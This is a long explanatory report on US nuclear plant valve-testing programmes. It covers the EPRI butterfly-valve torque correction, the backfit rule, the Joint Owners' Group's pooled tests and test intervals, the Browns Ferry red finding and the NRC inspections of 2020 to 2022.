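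EPRI told users to stop applying this part of the method to disks with recessed faces, to multiply the predicted torque for flat-faced disks by 1.05, and to review their old calculations. In a hypothetical example, the method predicts that a valve needs 1,000 foot-pounds of torque, and its actuator can deliver 1,300, a margin of 30 per cent. If the disk is flat, the corrected requirement is 1,050 foot-pounds and the margin is still 24 per cent. If the disk is recessed, the requirement could be as high as 1,450 foot-pounds, which would leave the actuator about 10 per cent short. The licensee would then need a better estimate or a stronger actuator.

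EPRI did not know which valves its customers had analysed, so it could not say whether any plant was unsafe. It sent a formal notice to utilities on 26 October. Southern Nuclear, which operates the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received it three days later. Its engineers found safety-related butterfly valves of the affected type at Vogtle, including in a system that ventilates the containment building. They found no case where anyone had used EPRI's method to calculate those valves' torque under gas flow.

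Vogtle therefore had no calculation to change. Southern Nuclear still reported the defect on 15 December, because its engineers had the software available and could have used it for those valves. It also entered the defect in its corrective action programme and said it would evaluate EPRI's restrictions. Both reactors stayed at full power, according to the NRC's *Potential Non-Conservatism in Butterfly Valve Torque Predictions Under Compressible Flow Conditions* (2004). The formal report came 96 days after Kalsi's letter to EPRI, which is quick for equipment that licensees test every few years, but it depended on Kalsi telling EPRI what it had found. The NRC may have known of the error sooner, because EPRI had said in October that it would send the agency's valve programme manager a courtesy copy of the notice.

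Kalsi also had a commercial interest because it sells a competing prediction method. EPRI's own review supported the finding, although it rested on limited comparisons and EPRI planned a fuller assessment for early 2005. In a sales brochure, Kalsi lists a 2010 EPRI notice about ball and plug valves and reports that EPRI withdrew its model for them.

The JOG also had to correct its own data after publishing its final report in 2006, when it discovered that it had misidentified the disk design of one butterfly valve in its tests. Reanalysis raised the highest friction coefficient for that valve's bearing from 0.23 to 0.31. The JOG told its members, and only one licensee reported using valves of that type. In September 2008, fifteen months after receiving the corrected pages, the NRC concluded that the programme's findings were still valid because the friction had remained stable over repeated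 tests. However, a licensee that had set up such a valve using 0.23 would still have needed to recalculate its margin, because the friction could be higher than it had assumed.

EPRI has continued to revise its method. The NRC responded to the software changes in version 4.0 with its *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Verification Letter for Electric Power Research Institute Report* (2019), sent in June, 27 days after the industry submitted the changes. Version 4.1 received a full evaluation, the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Associated with Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report 3002023774* (2024), released in April. EPRI's *Motor-Operated Valve Performance Prediction Program, Revision A* (2024), an addendum on the changes to the software, followed in November. NRC approval of a new version does not correct calculations that plants made with an old one. Under the position the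 agency took in 2006, each licensee has to work out whether the changes affect its own valves.

### The backfit rule

The backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, limits the NRC's power to impose new requirements on plants it has already licensed. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new regulation or a new staff interpretation of an old one. The NRC must normally show that the change would substantially increase protection of the public and that the increase justifies the cost.

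The rule has exceptions. The NRC can require changes needed for adequate protection of the public, whatever they cost. Under the compliance exception, it can also require changes that bring a plant into line with its licence, existing rules, or the licensee's own written commitments. A written commitment can therefore give the NRC grounds to act without a full cost analysis, even if the commitment is not itself a legal requirement.

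The NRC used the compliance exception for both valve letters. Its regulations already required licensees to design and test safety equipment so that it would work. Plant experience and research had shown that many valves might not work, and that the code's tests could not show whether they would. The NRC therefore saw itself as asking licensees to meet an existing standard. For Generic Letter 96-05, it wrote an evaluation of its objectives and reasons instead of a full backfit analysis.

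The choice of exception may have decided whether the letters were issued. A cost test based on the unfavourable estimates made after the Three Mile Island accident could have blocked them before licensees gathered the evidence showing how many valves were too weak.

The exception is also open to abuse, because general rules such as "equipment must work" are so broad that a regulator could present almost any new demand as compliance with them. When the Commission adopted the backfit rule in 1985, it said the exception was for plants that had failed to meet known and established standards through omission or mistake of fact. The valve factor fits that description well, since engineers had used a friction figure that turned out to be too low. The NRC's request in Generic Letter 89-10 that licensees plan for valves left in the wrong position by mistake fits less well. Boiling-water reactor owners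 opposed that part of the letter, and the NRC later dropped it.

### Whether to reopen an approval

Regulators have good reasons to let approvals stand. A licensee that spends millions of dollars on an approved method needs to know that the regulator will not reject it a year later without cause. New findings can also be wrong, or apply only to certain equipment. If EPRI's 2004 notice had automatically cancelled approval of its whole method, licensees would have had to redo calculations for gate valves and globe valves that the error did not affect. A company also has a reason not to pay for research if it expects every unfavourable result to reopen its licence.

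Frequent changes are expensive even when each is sensible. When the NRC proposed in 2015 to adopt the editions of the code that contained Appendix III, it calculated that the costs of the whole package would exceed its measurable benefits. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Codes* explains that the agency justified the proposal by adding benefits it could not quantify, including safety, and that it also considered the stability and predictability of regulation.

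The argument for reopening an approval is that it is only as sound as the facts it rests on. Regulators and vendors once accepted valve factors that later proved too low, and their acceptance did not make a valve any more likely to close. The licensee also knows more about its equipment than the regulator does. If an approval protected the licensee from later evidence, it would have an incentive not to look for any.

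The NRC's handling of the JOG report combined parts of both positions. When it accepted the corrected version in 2008, the NRC told the owners' groups that it did not intend to review the accepted material again. A licensee that cited the report would only have to show that the report applied to its plant. If the NRC's requirements later changed in a way that affected the report, the JOG or the licensees would have to revise it or justify its continued use. Licensees remained responsible for new evidence under Condition E and the NRC's position on EPRI's notices.

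This arrangement avoids a fresh approval for every published result, and for valves it seems the better compromise. Most new findings affect a limited group of valves, and a licensee can usually respond by changing a calculation, a switch setting or a test date. But the arrangement relies heavily on the licensee's judgement. If an engineer wrongly decides that a notice does not apply, the mistake may go unnoticed until an inspector reads the file or the valve fails. The arrangement would also work badly for a finding that undermined the whole method, because each licensee would be judging separately a question that only the regulator could settle for all of them.

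### The rule in 2026

The text of 20 July 2026 keeps the central obligation, which is to have a programme that ensures continuing capability. It also keeps the four conditions on Appendix III, but waives the first three for the 2022 Edition, which the NRC has now adopted. These changes came from the ordinary cycle of code revisions.

A larger revision is under way. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to review and rewrite its regulations as a whole. It also called for stringent limits on when the agency may demand changes to a reactor's design once construction has begun. That instruction is more relevant to new reactors than to valves in old ones, but it favours leaving approvals unchanged once they are granted. The order gave the NRC 18 months, until late November 2026, to issue final rules, so the July wording is a reliable guide to the duty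 only until the rules are revised.

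## How were test results from many plants pooled and turned into test intervals?

To decide how often to test a valve, a licensee needs to know whether the force needed to operate it grows with age or use, and how quickly. One plant cannot easily find this out, because it can run only a few dynamic tests and a change in one valve may not occur in others. The JOG programme, set up by four owners' groups, therefore combined tests from almost every American plant. According to Scarbrough, only five of the 103 operating reactor units did not take part: Callaway, Fort Calhoun, Palisades, and San Onofre Units 2 and 3.

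Under the programme, licensees first followed an interim schedule of static tests, at intervals of one to six refuelling cycles and never more than ten years. Meanwhile, they ran the shared dynamic tests over five years. The JOG then used the results to write a permanent schedule. The NRC accepted it in September 2006, and licensees had six years to adopt it.

### The test design

Each plant was to test two valves three times, with at least a year between tests. The JOG was looking for changes over time, so it needed repeated measurements of the same valve. Comparing old valves at one plant with new valves at another would not have separated the effects of age from differences in manufacture.

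According to Damerell and colleagues, the JOG started with 197 valves, expecting to lose some, and finished with 176. All plants followed the same specification, which covered the valve's condition, the state of the system around it, the instruments, and the order of the tests. Staff recorded the pressure difference and the stem's thrust or torque throughout each stroke. Many tests included two strokes in a row, so engineers could look for changes within a test as well as between tests. The JOG reviewed the data from each test and approved 513 tests, 15 fewer than three for each of the 176 valves.

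A core group of engineers reviewed the results as they arrived and notified participants of noteworthy trends, so licensees did not have to wait for the final report to learn about a problem. NRC staff also met with the JOG about every six months.

### What the tests found

| Valve type | Valves tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 134 | No increase in thrust with time alone, but low friction tended to rise with use |
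| Butterfly | 23 | No upward trend, but large swings in some bearings exposed to untreated water |
| Globe, balanced disk | 7 | No upward trend, but some unexpected changes in thrust in untreated water |
| Globe, unbalanced disk | 12 | No upward trend |

The JOG's engineers had identified several ways a gate valve might degrade. Friction between the disk and its seat could increase with use or exposure to the fluid, and the guides that steer the disk could corrode or wear. They found no increase in required thrust from the passage of time alone in the 134 gate valves.

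Friction rose in some gate valves under particular conditions. When staff took a valve apart and reassembled it, its valve factor usually fell. The factor then rose as the valve moved against pressure, until it reached the level typical of unopened valves. Some valves that did not work against pressure in normal service also had low valve factors at first, which rose during the tests. A dynamic test soon after an overhaul can therefore overstate a valve's margin, just as an early test of a new valve can.

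The NRC questioned whether the finding about age held for valves in steam. Research by the Idaho laboratory had suggested some signs of ageing in Stellite surfaces. One was that friction would fall between the first and second strokes of a test and rise again before the next test. The NRC thought it could see this pattern in the steam results, so the JOG counted how often it occurred. Among 30 pairs of strokes within a test, friction fell in 16 and rose or held steady in 14. Among 37 gaps between tests, it rose in 18 and fell or held steady in 19. Those splits look like chance, although the data came from only 11 valves, too few to rule out a modest effect. While preparing its answer, the JOG also found that it had mislabelled one steam valve in a graph, and it dropped one of its conclusions about steam valves.

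For butterfly valves, the JOG studied friction in the bearings that support the shaft. Friction in bronze bearings stayed steady in treated water, and in untreated water if a hub seal kept the water out. Without a seal, friction in untreated water could change significantly between two tests run back to back, though it showed no overall trend. The JOG did not establish why. A licensee with an unsealed valve in untreated water cannot safely rely on one measurement, even a recent one.

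The globe valves caused the fewest problems. Three of those with balanced disks, which have fluid pressure on both sides, were used in untreated water, and the thrust they required varied unexpectedly between tests. The JOG suspected that debris was building up inside the valves and then washing out, but did not prove it.

A static check of the actuator's output is enough if the licensee has a sound figure for the force a valve needs and the pooled dynamic tests show that this force will not increase. Scarbrough (2024) explains in *NRC Information Notice 2021-01 Update* that licensees may also use the shared tests to meet a later requirement, in Appendix III of the engineering code, for a mix of static and dynamic tests.

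### What pooling adds, and when it misleads

A simple calculation shows the value of a larger sample. Suppose a plant tests two valves and neither fails, where a failure means that friction rises by more than the licensee has allowed for. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

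(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Valves tested without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78 per cent |
| 7 | 35 per cent |
| 23 | 12 per cent |
| 134 | 2.2 per cent |
| 176 | 1.7 per cent |

The plant cannot rule out that three-quarters of its valves would fail if it has only two good results, but with 176 good results pooled from all the plants, it could be fairly confident that fewer than one in fifty would. This is an illustration, not the JOG's own analysis, since friction did rise in some of the gate valves.

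The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but three tests of one valve share whatever is unusual about that valve. It would therefore be wrong to enter all 513 data packages, which would give a bound of 0.6 per cent. The NRC raised a similar worry about the friction limit for gate valves in steam, which was based on 37 measurements. The JOG replied that the measurements came from ten valves, six of which supplied between four and eight each, and judged the sample valid. By that count, however, six valves supplied at least 24 of the 37 measurements.

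The calculation also assumes that the valves are alike. Good results from 134 gate valves are weak evidence about the bearings of a butterfly valve, so a licensee interested in balanced globe valves might reasonably count only the seven that the JOG tested, which gives a bound of 35 per cent. That bound is probably too pessimistic, because different types of valve share some of the same physics. For instance, the JOG did not test balanced globe valves with certain pairs of metals in their guides, but it had found stable friction between the same metals in gate valves.

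The JOG dealt with differences between valves in three ways. It split up groups whose valves behaved differently, for example by separating bronze bearings with hub seals from those without. It extended its results to valves it had no direct tests of if it had good reason to expect similar behaviour, but applied stricter test intervals to them. No plant supplied a test of a valve in air or nitrogen, for example, so the JOG relied on earlier laboratory tests that found similar friction in gas and water. It left out some valves altogether, including gate valves with certain stainless steel guides that regularly work against pressure in water hotter than 120°F, which it had not managed to test enough of.

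A licensee can also pool results within its own plant by testing some gate valves and applying the results to others. It needs at least four tests from at least two valves. The valves must have the same disk and seat materials, carry the same type of fluid, and be tested in the direction they must move in an accident. If they have to open, their guide materials must match as well.

The NRC asked whether the JOG should limit the size of these groups or require licensees to test a minimum percentage of each. The JOG refused, arguing that a sample has to supply the right information about the group but need not be a fixed share of it. The calculation above supports part of that argument, since the bound depends on the number of valves tested, not the group's size. But two valves are a very small sample, and the method is reasonable only because the licensee also has the pooled results and has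 grouped valves with matching features that affect friction.

### The test intervals

The JOG set the interval between static tests according to a valve's margin and its importance to the plant's overall risk. A licensee ranks each valve as high, medium or low risk, using an owners' group's method or its own. After allowing for uncertainties, a margin below 5 per cent is low, one from 5 to just under 10 per cent is medium, and one of 10 per cent or more is high.

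| | Low margin | Medium margin | High margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Medium risk | 4 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Low risk | 6 years | 10 years | 10 years |

A valve's interval can change between tests. If a new risk study moves a valve with medium margin from medium to high risk, its interval falls from eight years to four. Scarbrough adds that the JOG's intervals are set in calendar years, not refuelling outages, and include no grace periods. A licensee therefore cannot postpone a test because an outage is late.

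The licensee also puts each valve into one of four classes, which reflect how much the JOG knows about whether the valve's required force will grow.

| Class | Valves it covers | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Direct tests, or another basis the JOG accepts, show that the required force will not grow | Static tests at the high-margin intervals, provided the margin is positive |
| B | The same conclusion, but extended by analysis and judgement beyond the conditions tested | Static tests at the intervals in the full table |
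| C | The required force may grow or vary | Include an allowance for gate valves, or run dynamic tests or make changes |
| D | Outside the programme's scope | Devise and justify its own checks |

A high-risk valve with a margin of 2 per cent would normally need a test every two years, but if it is in Class A it can be tested every six years instead, because good evidence about friction takes the place of a larger margin. The NRC's conditions on margin and actuator output still apply.

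Globe valves cannot fall into Class C, because the tests found no increase in the force they need. For Class D valves, the JOG suggested dynamic tests in the plant, laboratory tests of the particular weakness, or data from elsewhere in the industry. Scarbrough says it is not feasible for a licensee to reclassify a Class D valve as A or B. The licensee therefore has a lasting duty to justify its own method for a valve that was put in Class D for lack of evidence.

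### One gate valve in five steps

This example uses an invented medium-risk gate valve with the same disk area (78.5 square inches) and accident pressure (1,000 psi) as the earlier example. Its stem and packing loads are also the same, but its actuator is stronger and can deliver 48,500 pounds. Its disk faces are parallel, so its valve factor is the coefficient of friction between disk and seat. The disk and seat both have Stellite surfaces, and the valve works in cold, treated water.

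The licensee first checks whether it calculated the required thrust with one of EPRI's methods. If it did, and the valve's settings meet the JOG's criteria, the valve goes into Class A or B immediately. This licensee used a measurement instead.

The second step removes types of gate valve that the JOG could not cover, such as those with the stainless steel guides described above, and puts them in Class D. The invented valve is not one of these types.

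In the third step, the licensee compares the valve's design and use with those the JOG studied. It considers the materials, the fluid, how often the valve moves against pressure, and what the valve must do in an accident. Some valves get their final class at this step, either A or D. The JOG tested many valves like this one, so it remains a candidate for Class A, depending on the last two steps.

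The fourth step is to check the quality of the thrust figure, which the licensee took from one dynamic test that gave a friction coefficient of 0.40. The test does not qualify, because staff ran it three months after taking the valve apart and the JOG wants a valve's friction to have settled first. The JOG accepts tests made more than five years after disassembly, or repeated strokes against pressure until friction levels off. A licensee relying on a single acceptable test must also add 0.06 to the friction coefficient, because friction varied a little even in stable valves.

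In the fifth step, the licensee compares its coefficient with a threshold, the level above which the JOG does not expect friction to rise. For Stellite in water the threshold is 0.57. The valve's figure of 0.40 is lower, so it goes into Class C, and the licensee must add an allowance every two years until it reaches the threshold. For Stellite in water the formula is:

increase in coefficient = 0.34 − (0.48 × current coefficient)

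The first increase is about 0.15, which raises the coefficient to 0.55. The second would take it past 0.57, so it stops there.

| | As measured | First two years | Next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Required thrust | 36,042 lb | 47,817 lb | 49,387 lb |
| Actuator output | 48,500 lb | 48,500 lb | 48,500 lb |
| Margin | +35 per cent | +1 per cent | −2 per cent |

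The first allowance uses up almost all of the valve's seemingly large margin. Under the table of intervals, a medium-risk valve with low margin would have a static test every four years. But after two years, the next allowance makes the margin negative. The licensee must then run a dynamic test at the next opportunity, within two years at most, and repeat it every two years. Alternatively, it can modify the valve or change its settings to provide enough thrust.

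Better evidence would also help. Suppose staff repeatedly move the valve against pressure and friction levels off at 0.45. That is still below the threshold, but the result now qualifies under the fourth step. The valve moves to Class A, with a required thrust of 39,967 pounds and a margin of 21 per cent, and its next static test can wait ten years. If staff take the valve apart again, however, the licensee needs a new justification for the figure.

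### Which numbers came from data

The friction thresholds rest mainly on measurements. For gate valves, the JOG plotted the change in friction between tests against the starting value. Low values tended to rise, while high ones held steady or fell. Part of that pattern would appear even if friction never changed, because a reading that measurement error has made too low is usually followed by a higher one. But average friction in valves that staff had recently taken apart started low and rose towards the average for the other valves, which suggests that some of the rise was real.

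| Sliding surfaces | Conditions | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gate: Stellite on Stellite | Water, air or nitrogen | 0.57 |
| Gate: Stellite on Stellite | Steam | 0.58 |
| Gate: chromium stainless steel on itself | Water, air or nitrogen, up to 120°F | 0.69 |
| Gate: chromium stainless steel on Stellite | Water, air or nitrogen | 0.70 |
| Gate: chromium stainless steel on Monel, a nickel alloy | Water, air or nitrogen | 0.71 |
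| Butterfly: bronze bearings | Untreated water, no hub seal | 0.39 |
| Butterfly: 300-series stainless steel bearings | Water, air or nitrogen, up to 150°F | 0.60 |

The amount of evidence behind the bearing thresholds varies widely. The bronze threshold rests on 61 measurements from 11 valves, and the stainless steel threshold on four measurements from one valve. The highest of those four was 0.50, and the JOG added 0.10 because it had so little data. For bronze, EPRI's prediction method had used 0.6, a cautious figure based on a single test of one valve. The pooled data supported a lower figure for the JOG's purpose, but the two are not interchangeable, because EPRI's is used to calculate the torque a valve needs and the JOG's to judge whether friction is likely to rise.

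The thresholds cover about 95 per cent of the relevant data, so a few results lie above them. The JOG argued that this was acceptable because the thresholds were never meant to be the highest friction a valve could have. One gate valve in hot water, for instance, had unusually high friction, but the JOG left it out of the threshold calculation because its friction stayed the same from test to test. A licensee with such a valve must keep using the higher figure instead of the threshold. Some licensees later misused the JOG's results as general design values.

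The test intervals came largely from engineering judgement. The JOG had chosen most of them by 1997, before the dynamic tests, and later converted them from refuelling cycles to years. It told the NRC that the intervals were "strongly based on judgment rather than specific calculations". The five years of testing gave the JOG no reason to change them.

In the table, a valve with medium risk and medium margin gets an interval of eight years, while one with high risk and high margin, or low risk and low margin, gets six. The NRC had expected valves along each diagonal, such as these three, to have the same interval, because greater margin should offset greater risk. The JOG said it had shortened the intervals at those two corners to give the valves extra attention. It had also limited low-risk, high-margin valves to ten years because the NRC was uneasy about anything longer.

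The friction allowances used in Class C also rested partly on judgement. The JOG based their general form on the data, in which lower friction values rose more, but made the increases steep so that most valves would reach the threshold in two to four years. It also used judgement to extend its butterfly valve results to 150°F, although the hottest water in those tests was 100°F.

In its 2006 evaluation, the NRC found all of these choices reasonable but warned that experience might require changes to the thresholds and intervals, and noted that some test results already exceeded the thresholds. It expected licensees to adjust the thresholds or intervals if untreated water caused unexpected increases in the force needed to operate a valve, and warned particularly about butterfly valves without hub seals. Where the JOG let licensees use their own judgement, the NRC held them responsible for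 having a sound basis for it.

In its answers, the JOG first wrote that licensees should consider "their own operating experience and test results". After the NRC objected, the JOG removed "their own", so that licensees would also have to consider experience at other plants. Damerell and colleagues print both versions.

### The correction of valve B22.4

Valve B22.4, the butterfly valve whose disk design the JOG had misidentified, had bearings made of Tefzel, a plastic. The JOG had treated it as a single-offset valve, in which the shaft sits behind the disk's sealing face. It actually had a double-offset design, with the shaft also to one side of the disk's centre. Engineers calculate the friction of such a bearing from the torque, the pressure difference and the geometry of the disk and shaft. Correcting the geometry raised the highest friction coefficient from 0.23 to 0.31, although the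 measurements were unchanged.

The JOG had told its members the new figure by 20 June 2007, when it sent the revised pages to the NRC. Licensees, including the only one that reported using this type of valve, therefore had the figure more than a year before the NRC completed its review.

The JOG corrected the graphs and the stated maximum, and set the threshold for Tefzel bearings at 0.31. If a licensee had used a coefficient of 0.25, for example, that figure would now be below the threshold, and the valve would fall into Class C unless the licensee had good enough tests to support it. The licensee would then have to test the valve against pressure every two years until it had such evidence, or show that the valve still had a positive margin at 0.31.

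The test intervals and the general finding about butterfly valves stayed the same. The NRC's evaluation does not say what the one affected licensee did.

The original mistake shows a risk of pooling, because a wrong description of one plant's valve put too low a figure into a report for 98 reactor units. The mistake did little damage because few plants used the valve. The JOG could correct the figure without new tests because it still had the measurements for each numbered valve, and it knew which licensees to tell.

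## Have these programmes worked, and where did they fail?

The programmes led licensees to find and correct many weak valves, and NRC inspectors who checked samples between 2020 and 2022 found mostly minor faults. But a programme protects only the valves that its operator puts in it. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the owner mistakenly left an emergency cooling valve out of the valve programme. The valve kept passing its routine tests, although the NRC estimated that it had been unable to do its job for nineteen months.

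### A valve that looked open

On 23 October 2010, operators were shutting down Unit 1 for refuelling. They started a pump in one of its two residual heat removal loops, which carry away the heat that nuclear fuel produces after shutdown. The control room lights showed that the loop's injection valve, 1-FCV-74-66, was open, but no water reached the reactor. The operators stopped the pump after 110 seconds and turned to the other loop, which worked. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, reported in *Licensee Event Report 50-259/2010-003, Revision 2* (2012) that the valve's disk had come off its stem and wedged in the seat, and that workers needed hydraulic jacks and heat to free it.

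The 24-inch globe valve is one of six of its kind at the plant. It normally stays open so that the loop can pump water into the reactor in an accident. Operators close it to use the water to cool the containment building instead. A threaded collar holds the disk to the stem, and in the late 1960s the manufacturer made this collar's threads too small. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) concluded that routine tests of the next valve in the line had trapped water under pressure behind the disk. When the actuator pulled on the stem to open the valve, the threads failed and the stem rose without the disk.

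If TVA was right, one routine test broke the valve and later ones failed to reveal the damage. Every quarter, staff opened and closed the valve and watched its indicator lights. They also had a procedure for checking at the valve that the lights were right. Both checks tracked the movement of the stem, which still moved normally, and neither tested whether water could flow through the valve.

Nobody knows exactly when the disk came off. The NRC's *Final Significance Determination of a Red Finding* (2011) dated the violation from 13 March 2009, when operators had last confirmed that the valve worked. On that basis the loop was out of order for 589 days, although the plant's operating limits allowed only seven. TVA thought the disk had come off before November 2008, because a test of the motor showed no sign of the force normally needed to lift a disk from its seat. It argued that water had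 pushed the loose disk open in March 2009. The NRC found the evidence inconclusive and thought the disk could have come off at any time after June 2006, when staff reassembled the valve after an overhaul.

TVA had reason to suspect this design. In December 1974 the disk of the matching valve on Unit 2 had unscrewed and stuck in its seat, and staff found out only when the system failed. In 1983 TVA fitted a new disk to the Unit 1 valve but kept the old collar, and nobody measured the collar's threads. Staff had another chance to find the fault during the motor test in October 2008, but TVA's procedure for such tests had no proper criteria for passing a valve.

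### The red finding and the appeal

The NRC grades inspection findings green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of safety significance, and on 9 May 2011 it graded this one red. Alabama Public Radio (2011) reported that the agency had issued only five red findings since 2001. The NRC (2011) said that the public had never been in danger, because no accident had occurred while the valve was out of order.

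In most accidents the other loop would have been available. The grade was so severe because the plant's fire plan in some cases assumed that the other loop was lost and relied on this one. NRC analysts recalculated the risk, generously assuming that operators would improvise other ways to cool the core without written procedures. That reduced the estimate about eightfold, but the valve's failure still added more than 1 in 10,000 per year to the frequency of core damage.

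TVA argued that it could not reasonably have found a manufacturing defect hidden inside the valve, and that the loop would have worked in a fire anyway. Its engineers had shaken a model of the stuck disk with air hammers and concluded that the pump's vibration would have freed the real disk within seven minutes, which was soon enough. The NRC objected that the estimate rested on very few tests, that parts of the model were at different scales, and that the hammers struck metal directly, whereas the pump's pulses travel through water. It also noted that running the system had not freed the stuck disk in either 1974 or 2010. However, the 2010 attempt lasted less than two minutes, so it is weak evidence against the seven-minute estimate.

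The NRC changed its grounds for the finding twice. In February 2011 it blamed poor design control and maintenance, but TVA then showed that undersized welds had probably not caused the failure. In May the NRC instead cited the engineering code, which requires staff to verify that a valve's position indicators are accurate. TVA's staff said that watching the lights and the stem met the code and was normal in the industry. The wording gave them some support, since the code said that staff "should" supplement local observation with flow meters or similar instruments where practicable, and the NRC had changed "must" to "should" when it revised its guidance on the point.

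TVA appealed on 8 June. Victor McCree, the NRC's regional administrator, decided that the appeal did not meet the agency's criteria but ordered an independent review. He upheld the red finding on 16 August in a final letter, *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2011). McCree conceded that the code needed clarification, because NRC staff and industry experts disagreed about what it required. He instead based the finding on the federal rule that licensees must have a programme to ensure their valves remain capable, and concluded that TVA's programmes were inadequate.

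The broad rule therefore supported a finding that the more specific code clause could not support. The risk of such a broad rule is that a regulator could, in hindsight, treat any broken valve as proof of a bad programme. At Browns Ferry, McCree could point to specific mistakes, including the missing test criteria and the decision to leave the valve out of the programme. His use of the 2008 motor test is less convincing. In May the NRC had called the data ambiguous because a valve known to be intact had given similar results. In August McCree cited the test as evidence that the disk had come off, without explaining why the earlier objection no longer applied.

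### How TVA left the valve out

TVA had at first included these valves in its Generic Letter 89-10 programme. In 1994 it hired an engineering firm to help identify valves that did not have to move in an accident, so that it could remove them from the programme. TVA classified the injection valves as passive because they normally stood open, the position needed to get water into the reactor. But operators also had to be able to close them to cool the containment.

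The NRC asked TVA to re-examine the safety functions of certain valves. In January 1997 TVA replied that its procedures did not require operators to close them, although the plant's emergency instructions did. In a 2004 letter, TVA left out the Unit 1 valves for similar reasons. NRC staff relied on both letters, and nobody corrected the error until after one of the valves failed.

In January 2012 the NRC cited TVA for giving it inaccurate information. The agency would normally have proposed a $130,000 penalty, but the five-year legal limit for bringing a case had passed (*Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant*, NRC, 2012). An operator can misclassify equipment and face no consequences for years if the paperwork looks complete and nobody tests the equipment thoroughly enough to expose the mistake.

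Both TVA and the NRC thought that staff might have found the fault earlier if the valve had stayed in the programme. They were right to be uncertain, because a recording from the 2008 test may have shown the fault and staff did not recognise it.

By February 2012, TVA had accepted that the wrong classification was one of three root causes. Staff had inspected the other five valves and found them intact, welded reinforcements onto all six, and begun adding them to the programme. TVA also restricted when operators could move the valves against a high pressure difference. In September 2011, inspectors had found the plant's written procedures generally acceptable but identified several problems in the programmes' requirements and in how staff carried them out, according to the NRC's *Browns Ferry Nuclear 95003 Part 1 Inspection Public Exit Meeting* (2011). The NRC (2013) still had the plant under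 increased oversight two years later.

The effects reached other plants more slowly. In 2017 the NRC added a condition to its regulations that requires licensees to back up indicator lights with other evidence, such as flow, that the disk has moved. The condition applies to a licensee only once it adopts the 2012 or a later edition of the code. In December 2020, more than nine years after the red finding, industry representatives were still disputing when the first such test was due. *Summary of December 8th, 2020, Public Meeting to Discuss Lessons Learned* (Bollock, 2021) records that the NRC counted two years from the plant's previous position test, while the industry wanted to count from the date a plant adopted the new edition.

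### The inspections of 2020 to 2022

From January 2020 to the end of 2022, the NRC inspected valve programmes at nuclear plants under a new procedure. The procedure, *Design-Basis Capability of Power-Operated Valves Under 10 CFR 50.55a Requirements* (2020), tells inspectors to use risk information to identify about 30 valves at each site and to ask the licensee for its calculations and margins. They then choose 8 to 12 valves for detailed review. The procedure allows about 210 hours per site, or roughly 20 hours per valve. The inspections covered valves driven by air, hydraulic pressure and other means, as well as motor-driven ones. A panel with members from every NRC region compared the draft findings so that all regions would apply the same standard.

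Scarbrough reports that inspectors found several green violations, for which the NRC did not issue formal citations. They also found numerous violations that were minor or that licensees had identified themselves, but he gives no totals. According to the NRC's *Information Notices* page, the agency first described the lessons in Information Notice 2021-01, in May 2021, and issued a supplement covering all three years in July 2023.

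Some of the mistakes resembled those at Browns Ferry. Nuclear Engineering International reported that licensees did not always include valves in the right part of their test programmes or use the correct assumptions when setting pass criteria. Detached disks also remained a concern. In 2017 the NRC issued a notice about failures of the stem-disk joint in a type of Anchor/Darling gate valve, and its 2023 supplement referred licensees to the owners' group's guidance on finding vulnerable valves.

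### Evidence used outside its limits

Several of the recurring faults involved licensees using figures for a purpose other than the one they were sound for. The clearest example is the JOG's friction data, which some licensees treated as a general database and used to calculate the force their valves would need in an accident. The NRC objected that the data were too limited for this, and that the licensees supplying them had analysed their tests in different ways.

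Licensees also kept using generic valve factors when a valve's own test had given a higher one. Suppose the invented gate valve from the earlier examples has an actuator that can deliver 52,000 pounds. With a generic valve factor of 0.57, the required thrust is 49,387 pounds and the margin is 5 per cent. If the valve's own test had given 0.65, the required thrust would be 55,667 pounds and the actuator would be 7 per cent short. The NRC also expects a licensee that finds a valve factor higher than the generic one to check whether other valves have the same problem.

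Inspectors found that licensees did not always reconsider a valve's classification after taking the valve apart, even though this work can temporarily lower its friction. Maintenance staff may have no reason to know that a routine overhaul affects an engineer's calculation, so the plant needs a procedure that connects overhauls to the calculation.

According to Scarbrough's summary, the NRC also stresses in its supplement that licensees need up-to-date risk rankings to set the JOG's test intervals. A change elsewhere in the plant can make a valve more important to safety, and an engineer who looks only at that valve's test results would not notice.

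The problem of valves outside the shared programme, the JOG's Class D, was well known before these inspections. The NRC had issued a notice about evaluating them in January 2012, and in 2023 it was still reminding licensees that they needed their own methods for such valves. One difficulty is that a licensee may have to pay for tests that benefit only a few plants.

EPRI's prediction method caused similar difficulties. EPRI assumed that staff would keep each valve in good internal condition, so a prediction may no longer hold if the valve wears. Licensees also cannot use EPRI's guidance on analysing static tests to predict performance against flow. Where a licensee uses the prediction method only as the best information available, the NRC wants someone to watch industry data for results that might contradict it. The NRC also found that some licensees had not fully checked their valve software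 before using it. For example, some computer records leave out the first part of a valve's movement, which makes the valve appear faster than it is.

### Why many of the faults were minor

In many cases the affected valves had enough spare capability to work despite the mistake. If the actuator in the last example could deliver 65,000 pounds, it would still have a margin of 17 per cent with the higher valve factor, so the valve would work even though the licensee's calculation was wrong. Scarbrough adds that the same issues might have been more significant in valves with less margin.

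This is partly a success for the programmes, which required licensees to correct weak valves and keep every margin positive. Margin also protects against undiscovered errors, but several small errors can together exceed it. A valve with a 15 per cent margin can tolerate an 8 per cent error in friction, but not that error plus an overlooked 10 per cent loss of actuator output. An inspector who judges each fault separately could call both minor.

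Some evidence also suggests that newer tests save money. The NRC estimated that the valve provisions in its 2017 rule would avert more than $25 million in costs, although it had expected the costs of the whole package to exceed the benefits it could measure. The $25 million estimate does not show how many more valves would work in an accident.

### What inspections reveal about safety

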